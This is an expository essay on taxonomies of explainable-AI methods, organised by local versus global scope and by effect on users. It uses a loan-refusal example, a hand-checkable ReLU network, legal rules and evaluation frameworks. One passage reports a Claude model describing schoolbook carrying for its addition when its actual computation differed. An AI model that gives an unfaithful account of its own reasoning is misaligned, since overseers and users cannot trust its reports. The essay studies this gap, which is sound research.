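# Classifying explainability methods by what they explain and what the explanation does for its user

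## Explanation methods and the two questions asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. It mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that give users information about a model or one of its outputs. One method might colour the parts of an X-ray that raised a diagnostic score. Another might approximate a complicated model with a short list of rules. The methods differ so widely that anyone comparing or choosing among them first needs a way to sort them.

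We can classify explanation methods largely by asking two questions. One is about the object of explanation, which may be a single output or the model as a whole. The other is about the effect of explanation, or how it changes its user, who may, for instance, come to predict the model better or gain the means to contest a decision.

These two questions come from several published frameworks rather than a single standard. The frameworks share the first question but word the second differently. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field and found many taxonomies that overlap but differ in focus. In their technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and offer a taxonomy of many more than two properties, which they call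 non-exhaustive.

### Why a trained model needs explaining

A trained model is a function that takes an input, usually a list of numbers, and returns an output, often a single score. A lender's credit model might take in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a score, and the lender might refuse everyone who scores below some cut-off. The function depends on its parameters, the numbers that fix how much each quantity counts at each step. A training program sets these parameters, rather than a person writing them by hand. It runs the model on past cases and keeps adjusting the parameters until the outputs fit the recorded results reasonably well.

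A neural network computes in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. An engineer who has the model file can repeat every step with simple arithmetic, but the computation is hard to follow because it has so many steps that depend on one another. Mittelstadt writes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a trained model can consist of millions of features in a web of dependent behaviours. The contribution of one weight depends on what many other units are doing, so the weight usually has no meaning on its own.

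People use the phrase "black box" for such models in two different situations. In the draft that preceded their specification, ISO/IEC (2025) call a system a "closed box" if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if its structure does not contain its criteria in an intelligible form. They add that millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible. A credit model whose parameters were published would therefore no longer be a closed box, but it would still be an opaque one.

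The problem is severe in large language models, which write text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's Claude models perform billions of computations for every word they write. When Anthropic's researchers traced some of those computations in early 2025, they needed a few hours to understand the result, even for prompts of only tens of words, and their method captured only a fraction of what the model computed.

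### What an explanation method returns

Nobody can usefully read a model's whole computation, so an explanation method gives its user something smaller, often a set of scores, one for each part of the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes this set as a list (a1, ..., an), where ai is the estimated importance of the i-th word to the model's output. A heatmap displays such scores as colours over the words of a text or the pixels of an image. One way to get the scores is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Another is to calculate the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to a very small change in the input. Sun's example is a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence, where the highest scores could fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Separate scores cannot show that "Rodney"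 in the claim matters because the same name appears in the evidence. To show that, a method has to score pairs or groups of words.

Other methods return rules by fitting a simple model, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), to the behaviour of the complicated one. Researchers often call the simple model "the explanation", which Mittelstadt finds confusing. Mittelstadt treats it as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements. This seems the better description, since a user still has to interpret a tree with thirty branches.

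An explanation can also consist of examples. The method might retrieve the past applicants most similar to the present one. It might also construct a counterfactual, which is a similar case with a different result, such as the same applicant with smaller debts, whom the lender would have accepted. Finally, some methods return text that gives reasons in ordinary language. When a language model writes such text about its own output, researchers call it a self-explanation.

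Readers cannot tell from an explanation's format what it explains. A table of scores for income, debts and payment history might describe one loan refusal or give averages over every application the lender received last year.

### Post-hoc methods and models interpretable by design

A post-hoc method explains a finished model whose training took no account of explanation. The alternative is to make the model interpretable by design, which means building it so that people can follow its computation. Mittelstadt lists linear regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) and decision trees among the usual candidates, provided that their builders limit the number of inputs or the depth of the tree. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) likewise counts such models as interpretable only if they are small or sparse enough. Size matters because a decision tree with forty thousand endpoints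 is about as hard to read as a neural network.

A small decision tree is a model interpretable by design if the lender uses it to make decisions, and anyone who reads it sees the actual decision procedure. The same tree is a post-hoc explanation if the lender decides with a neural network and an analyst fits the tree afterwards to imitate it. In that case, the tree may accept an applicant whom the network refuses.

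Much of the case against post-hoc methods rests on that possible mismatch. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and describes post-hoc explanations as approximations of a system's outputs, built by a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". This criticism is fair for a tree fitted only to inputs and outputs, but too strong for methods that calculate their scores from the network's own weights, which have other problems.

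Models designed to be interpretable also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody has verified it. Their example is attention, a component of language models that gives a weight to each word of the input. Some researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they show what the model relies on. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), by contrast, describes the interpretability of inherently transparent models as guaranteed to be faithful. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because following a short decision tree from top to bottom shows the entire computation, whereas attention weights show only one part of a very large computation.

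### Two people ask about a refused loan

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant. The applicant wants to know why, and what would have changed the decision, which requires a single-output, or local, explanation. An auditor examining the lender needs a whole-model, or global, explanation to learn what the model rewards and penalises across all applicants and whether it goes wrong for some group of them.

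European and American law both give the applicant's question some legal force. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an operator had refused a customer an Austrian mobile phone contract at €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and must be able to challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could help to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

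In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reason or disclose the right to ask for it, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), examination material from the federal consumer finance regulator. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* notes that telling the applicant that the score was too low does not meet this duty, but that the link between the stated reasons and the refusal need not be clear to the applicant. The two legal systems therefore require explanations of the same object, a single decision, but with different effects, since only the European rule requires that the customer understand the decision well enough to dispute it.

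On the auditor's side, American bank regulators in April 2026 replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models, all of which concern how a model behaves over many cases. It has less legal force than the applicant's right to reasons, because it sets no enforceable standards, according to an agency statement quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

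An answer that helps one of these people can be useless to the other. The applicant cannot learn why their application failed from a chart of how the average score rises with income, and the auditor can learn about only one applicant from a letter about that applicant's debts. Mittelstadt connects this with a view in the philosophy of science that whether an explanation is good always depends on somebody's interests and knowledge. On that view, the designer of a method cannot establish its effect by inspecting the method alone, because the effect also depends on who receives the explanation and for what purpose.

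### Faithfulness, and why a convincing explanation may lack it

Both the applicant and the auditor will assume that the explanation describes what the model did. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Sun adds utility, or whether the explanation helps users reach their goal. An explanation can score well on one and badly on another.

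Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path of computation roughly estimates the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks how the model got the answer, its reply describes the method taught at school, adding the digits and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible, because the method is sound and gives the right answer, but it does not describe the computation that took place. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

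The same gap can arise whenever the explanation and the decision come from separate sources. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which an extra component learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. This training rewards text that sounds like a person's reasons but does not tie the text to the model's computation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that self-explanations are faithful for related reasons. A language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how that process ran, and asking for an explanation can change the answer.

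An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical heatmap system. The system highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though every heatmap misrepresents what the model relied on.

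Whether this matters depends on what the user does next. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the supposed reasons for it, may base a legal decision on those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. They do not demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model. They would prefer researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

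This degree is hard to measure. A common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models may still predict a sentiment after all the words expressing it are removed, and that the missing words can themselves cause models to behave oddly.

### A network small enough to check by hand

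With a very small network these difficulties shrink, because anyone can follow the full computation and hold an explanation up against it. The network below has two inputs, x1 and x2, neither of which may be negative. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output score, f:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 + 2·h2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that many real networks use in their units. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−1) = 0. Without some such function between the layers, a network of any depth would collapse into a single weighted sum of its inputs. Here are the steps for two inputs:

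| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | h1 | x1 − x2 | h2 | f = h1 + 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 2·1 = 5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 + 2·0 = 3 |

So f(2,1) = 5 and f(1,2) = 3: the same two numbers, in a different order, give a different score.

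## The first axis: one output or the whole model

The applicant who asks about one refusal wants a local explanation, which explains why the model returned this score for this input. The auditor wants a global one, which explains how the model behaves or computes across inputs.

Local and global explanation also go by other names. A 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues used the terms outcome explanation and model explanation, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) equates with local and global explanation. The 2018 survey also treated model inspection and the design of transparent models as separate problems, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025).

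The philosopher Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes token functional transparency, which concerns one output, from type functional transparency, which concerns the whole model. For example, the program COMPAS uses a 137-item questionnaire to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Why it gave a prisoner a risk score of 80% is a token question, while how it weighs answers about housing against answers about education is a type question. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, equate token with local and type with global.

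Walmsley adds that discrimination is easier to detect in a whole system than in one decision, because analysts can compare the system's results across groups. Angwin and colleagues did this in 2016 and found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled African Americans as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Nobody can make such a comparison from a single score, and its defenders can usually find a plausible argument for it.

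### Two rules in one small network

The example network shows why the two objects differ. Its hidden unit h2 is ReLU(x1 − x2), so it is positive only when x1 exceeds x2. In that case

f = (x1 + x2) + 2·(x1 − x2) = 3·x1 − x2.

Otherwise h2 is zero and only the other unit contributes, which gives

f = x1 + x2.

These two rules and the condition that selects between them completely explain the whole model. Both rules give the same score where x1 = x2, so the score changes slope at that line but does not jump.

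At the input (2, 1), the score is 5, and raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers it to 4.9. At (1, 2), the score is 3, and raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 increases it to 3.1. Someone who studied only the first input would correctly conclude that raising x2 lowers the score there, but would be wrong to expect the same wherever x2 is at least as large as x1. An explanation of one input can describe only the rule that applies to that input.

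Going from the whole model to one output is easier, at least when the whole-model explanation is complete. Anyone with the two rules and the input can work out which rule applied. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, hold that anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) argues instead that global methods are of limited value for a specific prediction because they represent average behaviour. The two claims are about different kinds of global explanation. A full set of rules determines each individual case, but an average may fit none of them. For example, the slope for x2 is −1 at one example input and +1 at the other, so the average slope of zero is wrong for both.

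Large networks rarely come with a full set of rules, so many global methods rely on a collection of inputs. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes global methods as focusing on datasets. The collection is therefore part of the explanation. If x1 exceeded x2 for every past applicant, a method that fitted rules to those applicants could recover 3·x1 − x2 perfectly and miss the other rule.

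Whether explaining one output takes less computation than explaining the whole model depends on the model and on the question. Suppose the lender accepts every score of 4 or more. For the applicant at (2, 1), x1 = 2 alone guarantees acceptance, because the score is then at least 4 whatever x2 is. For the refused applicant at (1, 2), neither value alone guarantees refusal. A set of inputs that settles the decision for every applicant must therefore contain both x1 and x2.

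*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how hard it is to find the smallest such set for one case and for all cases. The one-case version is harder for decision trees and neural networks, partly because a single case can have exponentially many minimal sets. It is easier for linear models. In neural networks, it is harder to show that a feature is necessary for all cases than for one, but easier to show that a feature is redundant for all cases.

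### Explanations for groups of cases

Some explanations cover a group of cases, which is more than one output but less than the whole model. For example, the rule "Whenever x1 exceeds x2, the score is 3·x1 − x2" applies to infinitely many inputs, but not to all of them. An earlier page of Molnar's textbook, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, allows for a scope "somewhere in between".

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls this level semi-local and treats the axis as a gradual transition. Its examples include anchors, which are if-then rules that almost always hold for a group of similar inputs. Carrillo and colleagues instead class methods that cover a group of nearby cases as local. They also describe a progression from single cases to clusters, then to modules of the model and finally to the whole model.

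Unlike a local explanation, a group explanation gives its user the conditions under which it holds. The slopes at (2, 1), which are 3 and −1, are the same at every input where x1 exceeds x2, but they do not show where that region ends. An applicant who relied on them to plan a change in x2 could cross the boundary without knowing it.

### Søgaard's critique of ten taxonomies

Researchers agree more on the terms "local" and "global" than on which methods belong under each. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and judged each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. The division into local and global withstands this critique, and most of the problems come from the divisions that authors add to it.

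Some added divisions repeat information that other divisions already give. Carvalho and colleagues divide methods into those that work before, within and after the model. The last two groups repeat the distinction between intrinsic methods, whose explanations come from the model itself, and post-hoc ones. Methods in the first group do not refer to a model. In Molnar's scheme, every method that works on any kind of model is also post-hoc, so adding the post-hoc label to such a method gives no new information. Adadi and Berrada also separate methods for specific models from methods for any model, a boundary that moves when new kinds of model appear.

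Other schemes leave methods out. Das and colleagues sort methods into those that use gradients and those that perturb the input, but several methods do neither. Atanasova and colleagues add a class for simplification, but their scheme still omits some methods, including those that inspect attention weights. Its classes also overlap, since perturbing inputs is one way to build a simpler model. Danilevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leans towards local methods, and Søgaard notes that it omits many global ones.

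Several taxonomies mix criteria. Zhang and colleagues list "hidden semantics", the meaning of a model's internal units, beside rules and examples, which are forms of explanation rather than parts of a model. Kotonya and Toni have one class for explanations based on attention and another for rules, so a rule derived from attention weights belongs in both. Chen and colleagues separate approximations of a model from scores for its features, but LIME, described below, produces both. Guidotti and colleagues list outcome explanation and black-box inspection as separate categories, but a method can explain a single outcome by inspecting a black box.

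Søgaard also rejects the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc methods, because "post-hoc" means "after the prediction" for local methods and "after training" for global ones. Both meanings occur in the literature. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky et al., 2020) requires an additional operation after the prediction, while *Methods Overview* uses the term to mean after training. It seems better to settle on one meaning than to drop the distinction. If "post-hoc" always means "after training", a heatmap and a decision tree trained to imitate the model can both be post-hoc in the same sense.

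Six methods appear in more than one of the surveys, and Søgaard found that the surveys classify four of them inconsistently. One of the four is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score back through the network until each input has a share of it. Of the four entries for LRP in Søgaard's table, two list it as both local and global, one as semi-local and one as local. All four list it as post-hoc, but the local entry also lists it as intrinsic. The semi-local entry matches the survey by Zhang and colleagues but fits poorly with their definition, because LRP explains one input at a time. Carrillo and colleagues, whose survey is not among the ten, list LRP as local only.

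Six methods are a small sample, and the disagreement about LRP is milder than the count suggests, because no entry lists it as purely global. Analysts can run LRP on many inputs and average the results, so some authors may have classified it by that use. The disagreement over activation maximisation is more serious. In this technique, researchers adjust an artificial input until it excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the 2020 survey by Das and colleagues, introduces it as local, but the 2018 evaluation that described global methods as averages lists it as global. Global is the better label, since the technique shows what a unit responds to in general and does not explain the output for any given input.

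### A definition based on how the method works

Søgaard's replacement scheme ignores what a method is for and looks at its components, which can be of three kinds:

- A forward function runs the model on inputs, possibly after altering them, and records what the layers return.
- A backward function sends quantities such as gradients or relevance scores from the output towards the input.
- An inductive function fits new parameters by minimising an error over the model and a sample of inputs.

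A method is global if it contains at least one inductive function, and local otherwise. The other axis is based on forward and backward passes. A method is backward if it contains any backward function, and forward otherwise. Together, the two axes place each method in one of four cells.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Attention weights, influence functions, LIME | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition |
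| **Global** | Probing classifiers, concept activation, knowledge distillation | Methods that use training signals to change or extend the model's parameters |

LRP therefore belongs in the same cell as deep Taylor decomposition, which derives relevance scores from local approximations of the network's functions. Both methods work backwards from one output without fitting anything to a sample.

The definition gives clear answers in some awkward cases. Concept activation uses a sample of pictures to learn how a network represents a concept such as stripes, then measures how strongly that concept affects the prediction "zebra". Søgaard counts it as global even when someone applies it to a single picture, because the representation of stripes came from a sample. A challenge dataset, a collection of test cases chosen to probe a model's weaknesses, clearly counts as local because it need not be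 representative. This is odd, because people who build such datasets usually want to learn about the model, not about one output.

Søgaard makes this choice deliberately, because any local method can produce statistics about the whole model if somebody applies it to enough cases. But the resulting scheme sorts methods by how they work, while the applicant and the auditor need to know what a particular explanation is about. One could reasonably use Søgaard's definition for proving things about methods and the ordinary one for choosing among them.

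The scheme supports some general claims about methods. One is that methods from different cells cannot be equivalent, which narrows the search for equivalent methods. A known equivalence fits this claim. According to *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), multiplying each input by its gradient corresponds to the basic LRP rule applied in every layer, and both methods are local and backward. Another claim, made by Søgaard, is that local backward methods return scores only for the inputs and so cannot be used to compare layers. This looks mistaken, because LRP also assigns relevance to the units of each hidden layer during its backward pass.

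### Whether LIME is local

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a difficult case for this definition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain one prediction of any model without looking inside it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
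2. Create many altered copies by removing random parts, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the results, usually with a limit on the number of parts it may use.

The fit chooses the linear model g that minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the model being explained and π(z) is the weight of copy z. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

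The example network is small enough to do this by hand. If removing an input means setting it to zero, the point (2, 1) has four possible copies, with outputs f(2,1) = 5, f(2,0) = 6, f(0,1) = 1 and f(0,0) = 0. When all four have equal weight, the best-fitting linear model with a constant gives x1 a coefficient of 5 and x2 a coefficient of 0, so x2 appears not to matter. If each removal halves a copy's weight, the coefficient for x2 becomes −1/3. It approaches −1 as the weights concentrate on the closest copies. The network and the point being explained stay the same, so the user's choice of weights determines whether x2 seems irrelevant or seems to lower the output.

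Søgaard places LIME among the local methods, which is inconsistent with a strict reading of the definition. A single inductive function makes a method global, and LIME has one. It fits new parameters by minimising an error over the model and a sample, which is what an inductive function does, and Søgaard's own examples of inductive functions include linear approximation.

The best defence of calling LIME local is that it generates its sample from one input. Søgaard describes global methods as typically needing a representative sample and local methods as applicable to a single case, and LIME needs only one real case. Calling LIME local therefore fits the idea behind the definition but not its wording. A small repair would be to call a method global only if it fits something to a sample of separate cases that represent the model's inputs in general. LIME would then be local, as its inventors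 intended.

### Whether a local explanation can be unfaithful

The repair creates a problem for another of Søgaard's claims, that only global methods can be unfaithful. Søgaard calls a method faithful if its inductive functions reproduce their target without error. A global method fits an imitation of its target, and the imitation can be wrong, so the method can at best be faithful up to some expected error, and only on cases drawn from the same source as its sample. A gradient or an LRP score is computed directly from the network and doesn't imitate anything, so in Søgaard's view people can misinterpret it, but the method cannot be unfaithful.

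The claim fails if LIME counts as a local method, because LIME's linear model can also be inaccurate. In the example, the model fitted with equal weights gives 5.5 at the input where the network gives 5. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. To test LIME's faithfulness, they trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence for these simple models, but it doesn't show how well LIME does on a large network, where nobody has such a list to check against.

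Søgaard's test is too easy because methods that fit nothing pass it automatically. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heatmaps, which highlight random words, would apparently pass too. If random highlighting always counts as faithful, the test does not measure whether an explanation matches what the model computes.

More broadly, Zhang and colleagues observe that viewers read a heatmap's highlighted regions as a claim, roughly that the model made its prediction because it focused on these parts. That claim can be false even if the method calculated every number correctly. At (1, 2), both slopes of the example network are 1. Multiplying each input by its slope gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 2, which add up to the output of 3. In a heatmap of these scores, x2 would look like the main reason for the output. But f(1,0) is also 3, so setting x2 to zero leaves the output unchanged.

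Søgaard could answer that the scores are correct and the viewer has misread them. This is partly right, because the removal test also depends on the value chosen to replace x2. Lowering x2 to 1 instead of 0 brings the score down to 2, and x2 then seems to matter. The scores accurately describe the slope at (1, 2) but don't accurately predict what happens without x2, so nobody can judge a heatmap until its designer states what it is meant to show. This matters in practice for LRP, which has several variants with different rules. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* tested four of them. Variants can give different scores for the same output, so if users interpret all the resulting heatmaps the same way, some must be wrong.

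*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), however, requires explanations in every category, local or global, to be faithful. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the practical reason that false but convincing explanations lead people to place unsupported confidence in a model. A single heatmap can mislead a doctor in this way even if the method that produced it fitted no parameters.

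### What European law asks for

European law imposes duties concerning both single outputs and whole models. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about "the logic involved". That phrase could refer to a whole model, but in the Austrian phone contract case the Court of Justice tied it to how the automated credit assessment had used the customer's data to reach its result. Recital 71, which Walmsley quotes, refers more directly to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns the system as a whole. Providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, must give the organisations using them instructions that cover capabilities, limitations and accuracy. They must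 also make the systems transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a single decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set both articles to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so lenders need to check the dates in the current consolidated text.

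## The second axis: what an explanation does for its user

In the Austrian phone contract case, the Court of Justice required an explanation that would enable the customer to challenge the decision. An explanation might also help a refused loan applicant predict how the lender would score a different application, notice an error in the records, or feel better treated. Evidence that an explanation has one of these effects is only weak evidence that it has the others, so each effect needs its own test.

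### Six effects and the tasks that show them

A user can predict a model if they can say what it will return for an input whose output they have not seen. Experimenters test this by showing people explanations, giving them new inputs and comparing their guesses with the model's outputs. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) lists several such studies, including one by Huysmans and colleagues on different kinds of classifier.

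Spotting errors is a separate ability. An applicant may see that the model was wrong to count a debt they had already repaid without knowing what their score should have been. Researchers can test this ability by asking people to tell sound cases from faulty ones. In one test of LIME, participants had to choose between classifiers that were equally accurate but used different strategies, so they could not base their choice on accuracy.

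Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a test of it has to include both right and wrong outputs. If an explanation raises the share of right outputs that loan officers accept from 70% to 90%, but also raises the share of wrong outputs they accept from 40% to 80%, the officers trust the model more but are worse at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones.

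Explanations may also help people make better decisions. To test this, studies should compare people who see the output with an explanation to people who see the output alone, since otherwise any gain might come from the output. An explanation might also improve decisions without improving reliance, for instance by reminding a loan officer of a debt they had overlooked.

To contest or correct an output, a person needs grounds for disputing it or a change that would alter it. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants which values they would have to change to get a different classification from a decision tree. In the example network, with a cut-off of 4, the refused applicant at (1, 2) could answer that raising either input by 1 is enough. Such an answer is useful only if the applicant can act on it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) contrasts a refusal that depends on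 the number of active loans, which an applicant can pay off, with one that depends on age. Knowing that a refusal depended on age would not help an applicant change the result, though it might give them grounds for a complaint.

Finally, an explanation can leave its user satisfied. Researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire, such as the scale by Hoffman and colleagues, on which people rate from 1 to 5 whether an explanation is satisfying or has enough detail. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of XAI evaluation, argues that nearly any explanation that is not obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation. If so, a study whose control group receives no explanation cannot use satisfaction to show that a method is good.

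### Perceived and tested understanding

Perceived understanding is what users say they understand, and tested understanding is what they show in a task. Suppose an applicant at (2, 1) learns that their score is 5 and that the slopes there are 3 for x1 and −1 for x2. The applicant might sincerely report that they understand the model. If an experimenter asks about (2, 1.5), the applicant will correctly predict 4.5. If asked about (2, 4), the applicant will predict 2 and expect a refusal, but the network returns 6 and the lender accepts.

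Psychologists call this an illusion of understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found it in people who had received insufficient local explanations, especially those without expertise in the subject.

Speith and colleagues propose to define understanding through abilities that an experimenter can observe. They group these abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Their example is an AI system that ranks job applicants:

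- The hiring manager has to recognise that the number beside a name is a rank.
- April, a rejected applicant, needs to assess whether a protected attribute such as gender influenced the result.
- Sam, an external auditor, must assess the system's statistics and also predict that its outputs will stay fair.
- A developer who finds it unfair has to intervene in its internal processing.

The clusters form a rough pyramid, with recognising at the base and designing at the top, but people can have a higher ability without a lower one. Someone might be able to explain exactly how the system ranked April but know too little about the job to judge whether the rank was appropriate.

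*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts this approach for software requirements and counts a person as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. This is too lenient, because a manager who can only read April's rank would count as understanding the ranking. A useful requirement has to specify which ability the person needs.

Having an ability is not the same as understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that people can replicate a process without understanding what lies behind it. For example, anyone with a calculator can work out f for the example network without noticing that a higher x2 sometimes lowers the score. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something. Abilities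 still seem the better basis for sorting methods, because a study can check them and can add a harder task if the first one proves too easy.

The kind of understanding an explanation gives its user may depend partly on what it explains, so the two axes may not be fully independent. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), explanations of single predictions seem to help users understand why something happened, whereas a simpler model that imitates the whole system gives an account of the system itself.

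### From information to what people want

Few people want to understand a credit model for its own sake. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, set out a chain that connects a method to the wishes behind it:

explanation method → explanatory information → understanding → satisfaction of desiderata

Desiderata are the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands people have regarding a system. The context affects the last two steps. If the desiderata remain unsatisfied, that result feeds back into the choice or design of the method.

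Langer and colleagues distinguish five classes of stakeholder. In the lending example, the loan officer is a user, the engineers are developers, the applicant is an affected party, the manager who brought in the model is a deployer, and the officials who set the rules are regulators. Typical desiderata are well-placed trust for users, verification for developers, fairness for affected parties, acceptance for deployers and accountability for regulators.

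A desideratum such as fairness is substantially satisfied if the system has the desired property, and epistemically satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether it does. An explanation might enable an auditor to establish that a credit model is unfair, which fully satisfies the desideratum epistemically but doesn't make the model any fairer. For autonomy, the two kinds of satisfaction are more closely linked, because a loan officer who understands an output is also freer to depart from it.

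More understanding can also make a desideratum harder to satisfy. Users who learn where a system fails may trust it less, and applicants who learn how a selection test works may game it. In an earlier study by Langer and colleagues, participants given more information about an automated hiring system found it more transparent but accepted it less. A regulator might welcome that result even if the system's deployer would regret it.

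Langer and colleagues hold that understanding is crucial for satisfying desiderata in general, but this is doubtful as a description of what happens. Speith and Langer (2023) note in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that an explanation may raise trust merely by making an output appear justified. A deployer who wanted acceptance would then have it, although nobody had understood anything. The claim works better as an account of how explanations ought to achieve their effects.

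The ultimate aim of using an explainability method may also be far removed from explanation. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, separates this aim from the method's proximate aim, which is to explain some aspect of a model. In Boge's medical example, conference attendees were asked to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. If an explanation persuaded patients to accept the robot, the ultimate aim would be to save lives. Boge thinks the ultimate aim in legal settings is to establish who is responsible.

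Boge argues that this aim depends on the context of use rather than the individual. The lending case suggests that both matter, since the applicant and the lender share a context but may want opposite things from the same letter.

### What evaluation methods test

Speith and Langer use the chain to sort evaluation methods by the link each method examines. This cuts across the more common division into tests with experts on real tasks, tests with lay people on simplified tasks, and tests without people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) traces that division to Doshi-Velez and Kim.

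| Link tested | Tests without participants | Tests with participants | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Faithfulness, completeness | Ratings of the explanation | Whether anyone understands the system better |
| Understanding | Size of the model | Self-reports, prediction tasks, interviews | Whether self-reports are accurate, and whether smaller models are really easier to understand |
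| Desiderata | None found | Trust ratings, debugging, joint performance of person and model | Why the explanation succeeded or failed |

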